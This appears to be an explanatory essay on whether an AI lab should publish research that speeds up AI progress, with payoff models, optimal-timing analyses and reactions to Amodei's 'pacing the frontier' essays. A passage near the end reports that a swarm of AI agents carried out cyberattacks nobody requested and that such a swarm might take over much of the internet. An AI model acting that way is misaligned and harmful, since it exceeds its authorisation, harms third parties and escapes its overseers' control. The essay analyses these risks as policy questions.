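# Whether to publish AI research when faster AI progress may be good or bad

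## The decision and what makes it hard

AI researchers have traditionally published their findings, often with code, and other groups build on them. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have asked whether certain findings should stay private. Most of that debate concerns findings that a criminal or a hostile government could use to hurt people. A less familiar problem arises when a finding would mainly speed up AI progress as a whole, and the researchers who have it cannot tell whether faster progress is better.

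Suppose a team at an AI company discovers a method that makes training large models much cheaper, and must decide whether to publish it. The method works for any large model, whoever trains it and for whatever purpose. If the team publishes, rival companies, universities and start-ups will all get more out of the computers they already own, and more capable AI systems will arrive sooner.

*Core views on AI safety* (2023) described how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, handled this choice at the time. Anthropic classed work that makes language models more efficient as "capabilities" research, and generally did not publish it because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It was also wary of demonstrating what its models could do. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but began offering it to the public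 only when the gap to other public systems had narrowed.

Companies also withhold research for reasons unrelated to the public good. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, the Chinese science reporter 许悦 (2026) described a study of 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than a billion dollars) by John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team. More than half had never played a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint. Nur Ahmed, a researcher quoted in the article, attributed this to commercial incentives, since an AI company usually gains little by disclosing a technical advance, while patents protect a drug company that publishes. So a company's decision not to publish is weak evidence of what it believes about faster AI progress.

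### Misuse and acceleration

Publication can do harm in two ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom names both in *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of the ways true information can hurt people. An "enemy hazard" arises when an adversary learns something and becomes more dangerous. A "development hazard" arises when progress in a field gives people new capabilities that have bad consequences, whether or not any particular adversary was seeking them. Bostrom's main example of a development hazard is early basic research in quantum and particle physics, which laid the theoretical foundations for the atomic bomb.

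The debate over publishing AI research developed around concerns about misuse. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 out of concern that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined the question this raised, whether publishing a finding helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can apply it, and whether an easy defence exists. Publication can reduce misuse as well as enable it. Disclosing a software flaw often improves security because programmers can often patch it within weeks, but a new virus may have no vaccine, and then disclosure helps defenders less.

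Even so, everyone in that argument wants less fraud, and at best publication prevents some misuse. People disagree, however, about whether accelerating AI is good or bad. Cheaper training brings forward AI's medical and military uses, economic growth, and the risk of losing control of very capable systems. If the world is better off getting all of this early, then the acceleration that worried the team is a benefit, and more acceleration is a larger benefit. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave that possibility aside. Their framework covers direct, intentional harm, and they warn that it should be only one input to a decision about publication.

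The team also cannot withhold the harmful part and publish the rest, the way a laboratory can withhold the code for an autonomous weapon. A cheaper way to train models is about as general as a technique can be, and Bostrom (2017) pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that basic AI research typically yields techniques with a very wide range of uses.

At least one leading developer now lists faster AI progress as a danger alongside misuse. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 describes new safeguards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and help with frontier AI development. On the last of these, Anthropic wrote that "we remain uncertain about the severity of these risks". The safeguards limit what a model will help with rather than what a company publishes, but the worry about speeding up other developers is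 the same. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that much of the backlash was about Anthropic hiding the limits from users, a practice it then reversed. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, also objected that concentrating these capabilities slows science and technology and is "net negative for humanity". Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for frontier AI to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX backed him, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (2026), in *“模型太强而不敢发布”？*.

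### Two questions

Bostrom divides the problem into two questions: does openness lead to faster AI development and deployment, and is faster development and deployment desirable? He asks them about the short and medium term, but they are just as useful for the long term, where the stakes are highest.

Whether openness speeds up AI and whether faster AI is desirable are questions that call for different kinds of evidence. The first depends on how ideas spread, how much rivals can do with them, and how soon someone else would have made the same discovery. The second requires forecasts of what advanced systems will do and how ready the world will be for them, and it also depends on values. Bostrom's long-term assessment is favourable if one gives strong priority to people alive today, and uncertain if one counts all future generations equally.

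The team must judge whether faster AI progress is good and how much publication would speed it up, and answering one question does not settle the other. One member may be sure that the world needs more time, but that is a poor reason to withhold a method that a rival will publish next month. Another may be sure that publication would bring powerful systems forward by a year. She knows how much is at stake, but she can't decide how to vote until she judges whether their earlier arrival would be good or bad.

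The effects of openness also depend on whether one laboratory or every developer adopts it. Bostrom distinguishes a general rule that pushes every developer towards openness from a single laboratory's choice to be more open. A general rule might weaken the incentive to invest in research, since firms could no longer profit from exclusive ideas, and so might even slow AI down. A single laboratory's choice mostly avoids this problem. The team in the example is making a choice of this second kind, and the numbers below are for its paper alone. Shevlane and Dafoe, however, want researchers to ask which decision they would like to see "rolled out across the whole field". A policy for the whole field would have far larger effects than one paper, possibly in a different direction.

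### Release as a set of choices

A laboratory has more options than publishing or withholding its research. Bostrom describes openness as "not a binary variable, but a vector", and a laboratory can adjust each part of it separately. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) sort the options by what is released, when, and to whom.

The team with the cheaper training method could publish a paragraph that states the idea, a full paper with every setting, or the paper plus code, data and a trained model. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar range, ending in tools that anyone can use. They note that a paper without code or tools is harder for less capable groups to apply, though it often prompts further work that lowers the barrier. The team could publish now, in six months, or only after somebody else has, and it could share the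 work with everyone or with a chosen few. Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues (2018) had already raised both delay and selective sharing in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, including sharing only with organisations that meet conditions such as good information security.

Laboratories have combined these options. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat. The team published its research with the code for building the model and the dataset. At first it gave the larger trained versions only to researchers who wrote to request them, then released them to everyone several months later. Ordinary publication is partial too. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers always release a working system, and that many leave out the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication.

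The form of publication matters less than what is released. Many AI companies now put out blog posts and technical reports instead of journal papers. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told 许悦 that the important thing is whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check the work and build on it. The same test helps in judging whether a release speeds up AI progress, since the speed-up comes from what outsiders can newly do as a result.

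Even the bare news that something is possible can help a competitor. In his typology of information hazards, Bostrom uses the example of nuclear weapons to argue that showing a thing can be done makes others more likely to attempt it. If the team announces a very small training bill but keeps the method secret, it has still told its rivals that there is a low-cost method to look for.

Each of these packages would affect the speed of AI progress differently. The arithmetic is easier with only two options, so "publish" here means releasing the paper and code to everyone at once, and "withhold" means sharing nothing outside the team.

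### The payoffs

The decision depends on the probability *p* that faster AI progress is good on balance, the size *A* of the good or harm the team would do by speeding up progress if it publishes, and the net value *k* of publication's other effects.

Some of the effects included in *k* favour publishing and others count against it. Academic groups with small budgets could use the cheaper method to train models for safety research, which favours publishing. But shared methods also narrow the gaps between competitors. Bostrom describes a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. With a comfortable lead it can take that time, but in a close race doing so may mean losing the lead to somebody less careful. However, a closer race also makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, which favours publishing. In the example, these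 effects sum to *k* = 2, which mildly favours publishing, and *A* = 10. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratio of *k* to *A* matters.

Withholding has a value of 0 as a baseline for comparison, but it can still have effects. The team can use its method in-house whether or not it publishes, and the computer scientist Emma Pierson points out in 许悦's article that secret research, like published research, may speed up worrying models. *A* therefore covers only the extra acceleration that publication adds.

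| | Faster progress is good (probability *p*) | Faster progress is bad (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | *k* + *A* = +12 | *k* − *A* = −8 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of publishing is the average of the two outcomes in the top row, each weighted by its probability:

*p*(*k* + *A*) + (1 − *p*)(*k* − *A*) = *k* + *A*(2*p* − 1)

Withholding is worth 0, so the two options tie when this expression equals 0. Solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

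*p* = (*A* − *k*) / 2*A* = (10 − 2) / 20 = 0.4

A team that maximises expected value publishes if it thinks the chance *p* that faster progress is good is above 40%, and withholds if it thinks the chance is lower. At *p* = 0.5 the acceleration term is zero, so publishing is worth *k*, or 2 units. At 0.6 it is worth 4, and at 0.3 it is worth −2. Each change of 0.1 in *p* moves the result by 2 units, as much as *k* itself. A team that can only narrow *p* to between 0.3 and 0.6 therefore does not know whether publishing has positive or negative expected value.

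The example is hard partly because *A* is larger than *k*, ignoring *k*'s sign. Otherwise, the break-even point would not lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the team could decide without settling whether faster progress is good. With *k* = 12 and *A* = 10, publishing would come out ahead even if faster progress were bad, and with *k* = −12 it would come out behind even if faster progress were good. Bostrom suspected that openness matters less through its effect on speed than through its other strategic effects, because a little more openness should change the pace of AI only modestly. If that holds for a given finding, the team should spend its time on *k*.

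The table also simplifies by giving the good and the harm the same size. If the harm from acceleration were 30 units and the good still 10, the break-even probability would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Someone who thinks faster AI risks a permanent catastrophe will want to change the entry for harm before arguing about *p*.

A team that cannot settle on a value for *p* has four main rules to choose from. The first is to publish by default, unless someone shows a specific and serious reason not to. The second is to withhold by default, until someone makes a good case for release. The third is to defer to cluelessness, which means accepting that there are weighty reasons on both sides and no defensible way to balance them, and choosing on grounds that do not require a value for *p*. The fourth is to wait, or to release only part of the finding, so that the team can still decide when it knows more.

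## Checking whether the sign is really unknown

Before choosing among these rules, the team should check that it needs one. It may say "we can't tell whether faster AI is good" after careful thought, or because nobody has tried to work it out. A team that has tried can name the assumptions its answer depends on and say roughly how far they would have to shift to change it.

The sign of acceleration is positive if getting more capable AI sooner is good on balance, and negative if it is bad. Several authors have built models that bear on this. Most of these models calculate the best date for the world to launch a very powerful AI system, given that the launch might go catastrophically wrong and that safety research may lower the danger over time. A small speed-up is good if the world is on course to launch later than that date, and bad if it is on course to launch earlier.

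### Whose interests count

Bostrom judged faster AI progress favourable by a person-affecting standard, which considers people alive today, but uncertain by an impersonal one, which counts every generation equally. People alive today can benefit from advanced AI only if it arrives before they die, so they have a strong interest in speed. Across all generations, getting advanced AI a few years earlier matters little compared with existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Faster AI might lower that risk by helping to protect against engineered pandemics or nuclear war, or raise it by leaving less time to make AI safe.

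### A model for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what the person-affecting standard implies. He compares building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

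His simplest model allows two choices, launching now or never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

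(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The general version is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of life before and after.

The 97% threshold depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of remaining life. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. Somebody who puts the risk at 50% should launch if they expect 1,400 years, but not if they expect 60. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the threshold would rise to 67%, and the same person should launch.

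A published training method changes when AI arrives, so the more relevant model is the one in which Bostrom lets the launch date vary. Each year of waiting costs lives, because about 2.5% of people die at the assumed rate. It also gives safety researchers another year to reduce the risk. If safety work cuts the risk at a steady rate *λ*, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

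*r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *λ*)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year (*λ* ≈ 0.105), *r* is about 19%. If it removes half each year (*λ* ≈ 0.69), *r* is about 3%. Faster safety progress makes waiting more productive, so it pays to hold out for a lower risk. The tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay, counted from a starting point at which launch is already possible:

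| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

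The delays are longest in the middle rows, because waiting doesn't help if safety work achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if it works very quickly.

Some of these results change a lot depending on how future life is valued, even when the facts about AI stay the same. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the table shows no delay. When Bostrom discounts future years of life at 3% a year, the best delay becomes 29 years. When he also makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now, it returns to zero. When he then adds a modest aversion to gambling with one's life, it becomes 4.4 years.

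Another version divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas. In the second, AGI exists but its developers have not yet deployed it at scale. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. A month of waiting helps most at that point, so in many of his scenarios it is best to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

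The team's cheaper training method would shorten the first phase. Bostrom argues that this could be good, provided that somebody pauses in the second phase. A close race makes that pause less likely, and Bostrom estimates that current leads are only a few months. Publishing the method could narrow those leads further and prevent the pause on which the argument for speed depends.

### Objections to the model

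Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy, because it leaves out future generations and nobody can simply choose a launch date. He also says a pause could backfire if development moved into military programmes or to less cooperative countries, or if computing power built up during the pause and made later progress more abrupt.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström regards these caveats as a way to deny responsibility for a conclusion that readers will take as advice to hurry. He argues that most people care about more than their own years of good life, and would not accept a large chance of everyone dying, even in exchange for living to 1,000. He also faults Bostrom for ignoring consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. This objection is about who may take the gamble, so it would apply even if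 the gamble were a good one.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised similar points under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit wrote that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting standard is the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs.

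Oliver Habryka objected that the moral premise settles the answer in advance. If only existing people matter, and only AI can give them very long lives, then almost any gamble on AI is worth taking. Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that philosophers routinely work out what a view implies without endorsing it, and that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. Habryka still sees a large difference between caring less about future people and being indifferent to human extinction.

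Habryka is right that the 97% depends mostly on the premise. Team members who reject the premise can therefore set the figure aside without disputing any forecast about AI, and those who accept the premise now know how much of their enthusiasm for speed comes from a moral view.

Another commenter pointed out that a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used AI to hold everyone else in permanent servitude. The simple model counts failure as zero further years of life. If failure were as bad as success is good, the 97% threshold would fall to about 49%.

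### Counting future generations

Bostrom credits an earlier model by Binder, from 2021, with a simple treatment of the impersonal case. It weighs two kinds of risk to humanity. State risk builds up in every year that humanity goes without superintelligence's protection against other dangers, such as bioweapons. Transition risk is the one-off danger of the launch itself. The best time to launch comes when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as the yearly state risk. If the state risk is a constant *b*, and safety work cuts the transition risk at a steady rate *λ*, the acceptable risk is

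*r* = *b* / (*b* + *λ*)

This resembles the formula for people alive today, but *b* covers only dangers that could end humanity, not ordinary deaths. If *b* is 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the acceptable risk is about 1%. With the same safety progress, it was 19% for people alive today, so changing only the moral standard makes the acceptable risk about twenty times smaller.

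The philosopher Toby Ord makes the sign depend on a different fact, whether progress itself brings about humanity's end. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines every kind of progress, moral and political as well as technical, happening a year earlier. This is clearly good if the date of humanity's end is fixed, say by an asteroid. But if progress causes the end, for example through an invention that destroys civilisation soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year earlier.

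Suppose the quality of life would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in five successive years, a total of 15, and then humanity would end. Advancing progress by a year without changing the end date gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, a total of 20. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity gets 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 14, because it loses the first year and gains nothing in return. Ord does not say which case is more likely. He also notes that speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others is a separate matter. The team would be doing something closer to that.

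The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, are more favourable to speed. If dangerous technology already exists, standing still is not safe. Further development can bring protective technology sooner and make societies rich enough to spend more on safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Doing a risky experiment sooner does not by itself change the total risk from experiments. But if doing twice as many experiments in a year more than doubles that year's danger, faster growth adds to this risk. This could happen in AI development if new models arrive too quickly for safety teams to keep up.

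### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs higher living standards against the risk of extinction. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile if the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the United States today, since people there value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

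At a yearly risk of 1%, the ratio is 10 and the AI is worth running, but at 2% the ratio is 5 and the best choice is to shut it down at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but experts disagree about the risk by much more than one percentage point.

At 1%, how long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and taking a one-in-three chance of extinction. With somewhat stronger risk aversion, which is also a common assumption in economics, it should stop after four and a half years, when the total chance of extinction would have reached 4%.

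Jones finds one major exception to this caution, when AI also makes people live longer. Large risks can then become acceptable again, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. Bostrom's tolerance for risk also comes from expecting longer lives, so a team that expects AI to bring wealth but not much longer lives should give his high thresholds little weight.

### What extra time would buy

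The models of Bostrom and Binder take the rate of safety progress as an input, while *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by economist Li Gan (2026), treats it as the main unknown. Some danger comes from having a capable AI model in the world and grows each month the model is there. Other danger comes from each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. Slowing down increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless researchers use the time to make the next model safer.

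In Gan's numerical scenario, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the laboratory instead spends up to a year mainly on safety research before resuming development, the chance can fall to 8%. But if safety research is less than roughly 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep the monthly risk under his cap without delaying development by more than a year. The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

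*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the basic argument for slowing down, which is that safety progress takes time even if AI systems do most of the research. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that extra time is more valuable now than it was in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote in September that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He argued that current models are a rich source of evidence, and that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His account of 2023 fits poorly with Anthropic's policy that year of holding back capabilities research.

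Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He valued the benefits of advanced AI, did not want authoritarian states to build it first, and believed that careful developers could make its risks very small. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would begin with an experimental wait of 14 days.

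Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this was far too little. He estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume the work as slowly as possible without losing to China.

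Others were harsher. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, Dave Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while its chief executive proposed how to slow it. A slowdown might protect Anthropic's lead, so the team should check Amodei's reasons instead of relying on his authority.

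Amodei and Lifland disagree about stopping, but they both want AI to advance more slowly than it does now, and the team's paper would make it advance slightly faster. A team that accepts either man's view can therefore treat the sign as negative without deciding whether a pause is wise. But they are only two people, and both were already worried about the risks.

Amodei's position has moved during 2026, but less than Häggström's account suggests. Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was only partly an argument for accelerating AI, though Häggström grouped it with Bostrom's paper as one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, described it as a warning about imminent risks, and Quartz wrote that it "scans like a threat assessment". Häggström acknowledged its long list of dangers, but based his case on Amodei's insistence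 on pushing ahead with more capable AI and on the essay's last line, "We have no time to lose." In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions moved too slowly for AI. By September, eight months after warning about the dangers while building at speed, he was asking the whole industry to slow down. This shift would change his advice to a team with a paper to publish, although it is not a complete reversal from "faster is good" to "faster is bad".

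### A short test

The team can test its own uncertainty in the same way, by writing down its assumptions, changing one at a time to another value that someone on the team would defend, and recording whether the sign changes.

Suppose the team expects that, without its paper, the world would launch superintelligence when the risk of catastrophe was 10%. The two formulas above give the acceptable risk under each set of assumptions. Acceleration is good if the acceptable risk is above 10%, because the world would otherwise wait too long, and bad if it is below 10%.

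| Assumptions | Acceptable risk | Faster progress is |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count; success gives them 1,400 years; safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk a year | 19% | Good |
| The same, but safety work removes 50% a year | 3% | Bad |
| The same as the first row, but safety work removes 1% a year | 69% | Good |
| The same as the first row, but success gives people 60 years | 6% | Bad |
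| All generations count; other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of ending humanity; safety work removes 10% a year | 1% | Bad |
| The same as the row above, but other dangers carry a 2% yearly risk | 16% | Good |

The expected risk at launch needs varying too. At 25% instead of 10%, only the third row would still favour speed.

A team that would seriously defend every row does not know the sign, but its individual members may know more than they think. One of them counts all generations equally and puts the yearly risk from other dangers well below 1%. She should conclude that faster progress is bad at the expected launch risk of 10%, if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Her *p* is probably below the break-even point of 0.4.

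Her colleague gives priority to people alive today and expects AI to end ageing. For him, the sign depends on whether safety work removes more or less than about 20% of the remaining risk each year, so he should look for evidence on that rate. If he finds none and thinks the rate is equally likely to be above or below 20%, his *p* is 0.5, and publishing is worth 2 units. If he can't defend those odds, the later rules apply to his kind of uncertainty.

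The formulas also assume that safety progress depends on how much time passes. If it depends mostly on having capable systems to study, as Bostrom and Amodei both suggest in part, then faster AI also brings some safety progress forward, and a "bad" in the table could become "good". The team should vary this assumption along with the others, and date its answers, since they can change within months as the models change.

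## Estimating how much publication would speed AI up

A team that has tested its assumptions and still can't tell whether faster AI is good may not need to know. The answer can change whether the team should publish only if *A* is larger than the absolute value of *k*. That is the case in the payoff table, where *A* is 10 and *k* is 2.

Suppose the team finds that its paper would hardly change the pace of AI, and lowers *A* to 1. Publishing is then worth +3 if faster progress is good and +1 if it is bad, while withholding is still worth 0. Since publishing is better in both cases, colleagues who disagree about whether faster progress is good should still all vote to publish.

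This is less reassuring for someone who thinks acceleration could do much more harm than good. If the good is worth 1 unit and the harm 3, publishing is worth +3 or −1, so the decision again depends on whether acceleration is good or bad. She should compare *k* with the harm she fears, even if the good is small.

### What rediscovery does to *k*

If a rival will soon publish the same method, publishing first speeds AI up less but also brings less benefit, so the expected rediscovery alone is not a reason to publish.

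Suppose the team expected a rival to publish in 200 days and now expects it in 20. Its own paper would bring the method to everyone only 20 days sooner, so *A* falls from 10 to about 1. University safety groups would also get the method only 20 days sooner, so *k* falls to 0.2 if all of it depends on timing. Publishing is then worth +1.2 or −0.8. Less is at stake, but the break-even probability is still 0.4, so the decision is no easier.

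*A* might instead be small because the leading laboratories already use the method in private. A paper would not speed up their work, but it would still help the universities, so *k* could stay near 2 while *A* drops to 1. In that case the team can publish without deciding whether faster AI progress is good or bad. Some parts of *k*, such as the example the team sets for other laboratories, also remain even if someone else soon rediscovers the method.

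### An estimate in days

The team can estimate the acceleration by multiplying four numbers:

days gained = days to rediscovery × share of the field that would adopt the method × share of those adopters that don't already have it × gain per adopter

The "field" means the work that brings more capable AI closer, so the team should weight each group by its contribution to that work. A thousand small groups may count for less than one leading lab. The "gain" is the increase in an adopter's pace of progress while it has the method. Halving the cost of training doesn't double that pace, because an adopter also needs data, ideas and time to run experiments.

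Adopters will need some weeks to get the method working, but the team can ignore this delay. Adopters would need just as long after a rival's paper, so the delay moves both adoption dates by the same amount.

| | Low case | Best guess | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to rediscovery | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Share of the field that adopts | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of adopters without the method | 40% | 50% | 80% |
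| Gain per adopter | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Days gained | 1 | 10 | 60 |

These inputs are invented. If one unit is the value of moving AI by one day, the best guess gives *A* = 10, as in the running example. Whether faster AI is good or bad then affects the decision to publish whenever publication would speed AI up by more than two days.

The low and high cases differ by a factor of 60, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 4. The inputs also tend to vary together. If most leading laboratories already have the method, one of them will probably publish it fairly soon, so a large overlap often means a short wait.

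A team that thinks the low case is by far the most likely still has to consider whether faster AI progress is good or bad. The expected value of publishing depends on the average of *A*, if the size of the acceleration doesn't depend on whether it is good. With a 90% chance of one day and a 10% chance of 60, the average is 6.9 days, more than three times *k*.

The result is also closer to an upper bound than a forecast. If the next large model has to wait for a data centre that opens in the autumn, a laboratory that is ready ten days early may not finish the model any sooner.

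### Does openness speed up research?

Bostrom expected extra openness to have only a modest effect. His reason for the short term was that so much research was already public. When he wrote, in 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Leading companies are more secretive now, so outsiders may learn more from a paper on how to train models cheaply than they would have then. But the companies may already know the method. His estimate is therefore a weak guide to the effect of publishing this paper.

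A modest effect can still matter, because the team needs *A* to be small compared with *k*, which is a much stricter test than being small compared with the whole course of AI development.

The worry that a general rule of openness would weaken the incentive to do research goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter in the 1940s. Free access spreads existing ideas faster, but it removes the temporary monopolies that help pay for new ones.

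Bostrom gives several reasons why companies would keep investing anyway. They need researchers of their own to understand what others publish. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a head start even without secrecy. A company may also own something that becomes more valuable when everyone has the idea. For example, a mining company profits from a new extraction technique if it owns deposits that were previously out of reach. Similarly, more efficient training lets an AI company with large data centres do more with them. And many talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish, because publishing builds their reputation.

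Sharing results also keeps rivals from duplicating each other's work. Bostrom concluded that there may be no general answer to whether a field-wide rule of openness would speed up or slow down progress.

A single laboratory's choice has less effect on everybody's incentives, but it still has some. Bostrom cites a 2003 model by Saint-Paul in which a philanthropist pays for innovations and gives them away. Under some assumptions, private companies respond by cutting their own research so much that overall growth slows. Bostrom still thought open science would plausibly speed progress when the work is theoretical or improves a process, rather than creating a product that competes directly with commercial ones. A cheaper way to train models improves a process, so the team should expect its paper to speed AI up. If the paper did slow AI down, the two columns of the payoff table would swap, and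 the people who want more time would have a reason to publish.

### Do safety researchers' ideas matter to capabilities?

Some findings that speed up AI come from people who were trying to make it safer. Hobbhahn and Räuker, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mention more efficient training techniques as a possible accidental finding of this kind. To estimate the size of the safety community, they searched for papers from 2021 with a list of safety keywords and found 533. Searches for machine learning and artificial intelligence in general returned between 35,000 and 47,000, so safety papers were between 1.1% and 1.5% of the total, which they rounded to about 1 in 100.

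They called this count a starting point and suggested counting money or employees instead. The count is also five years old, and keyword searches miss some safety work and include some work that isn't about safety.

One argument for publishing safety research freely is that few people work on it. If ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and both groups have equally good ideas, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up AI progress by only about 10%. The by-products of their safety research must speed it up by less than that. But if they all stopped publishing, safety research might slow down badly, because researchers could no longer build on each other's work.

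The usual counterexample is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It came partly out of safety research and helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a popular product, though people who work on AI risk disagree about how much it sped up AI progress. Hobbhahn and Räuker also suspected that safety researchers speed AI up more than one would expect from their numbers, because many of them focus on the most advanced systems.

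This debate settles very little for the team with the cheaper training method. An average over thousands of papers can't show how much one unusually useful paper would speed AI up, and the team already knows that its method works. The argument applies better to a safety group whose results might slightly advance capabilities.

What the team's company has already revealed may matter more. Hobbhahn and Räuker quote a claim by EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, that more than 99% of the damage from releasing GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. The figure is a guess, but if the company has already announced how little it spent on training, the team's paper would add less.

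### Evidence on rediscovery

On two occasions in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the same mathematical breakthrough on the same day. The first concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a basic type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The Russian science reporter Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reported that models at both companies independently refuted it. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dates both announcements to 26 October and the core discovery to 16 October.

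In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, which computer scientists had been trying to show since 1979. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* that OpenAI posted its proof 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic, on the morning of 24 November, Beijing time. OpenAI's proof came with about 440,000 lines of computer-checkable proof, so the company had almost certainly started work before it saw Anthropic's.

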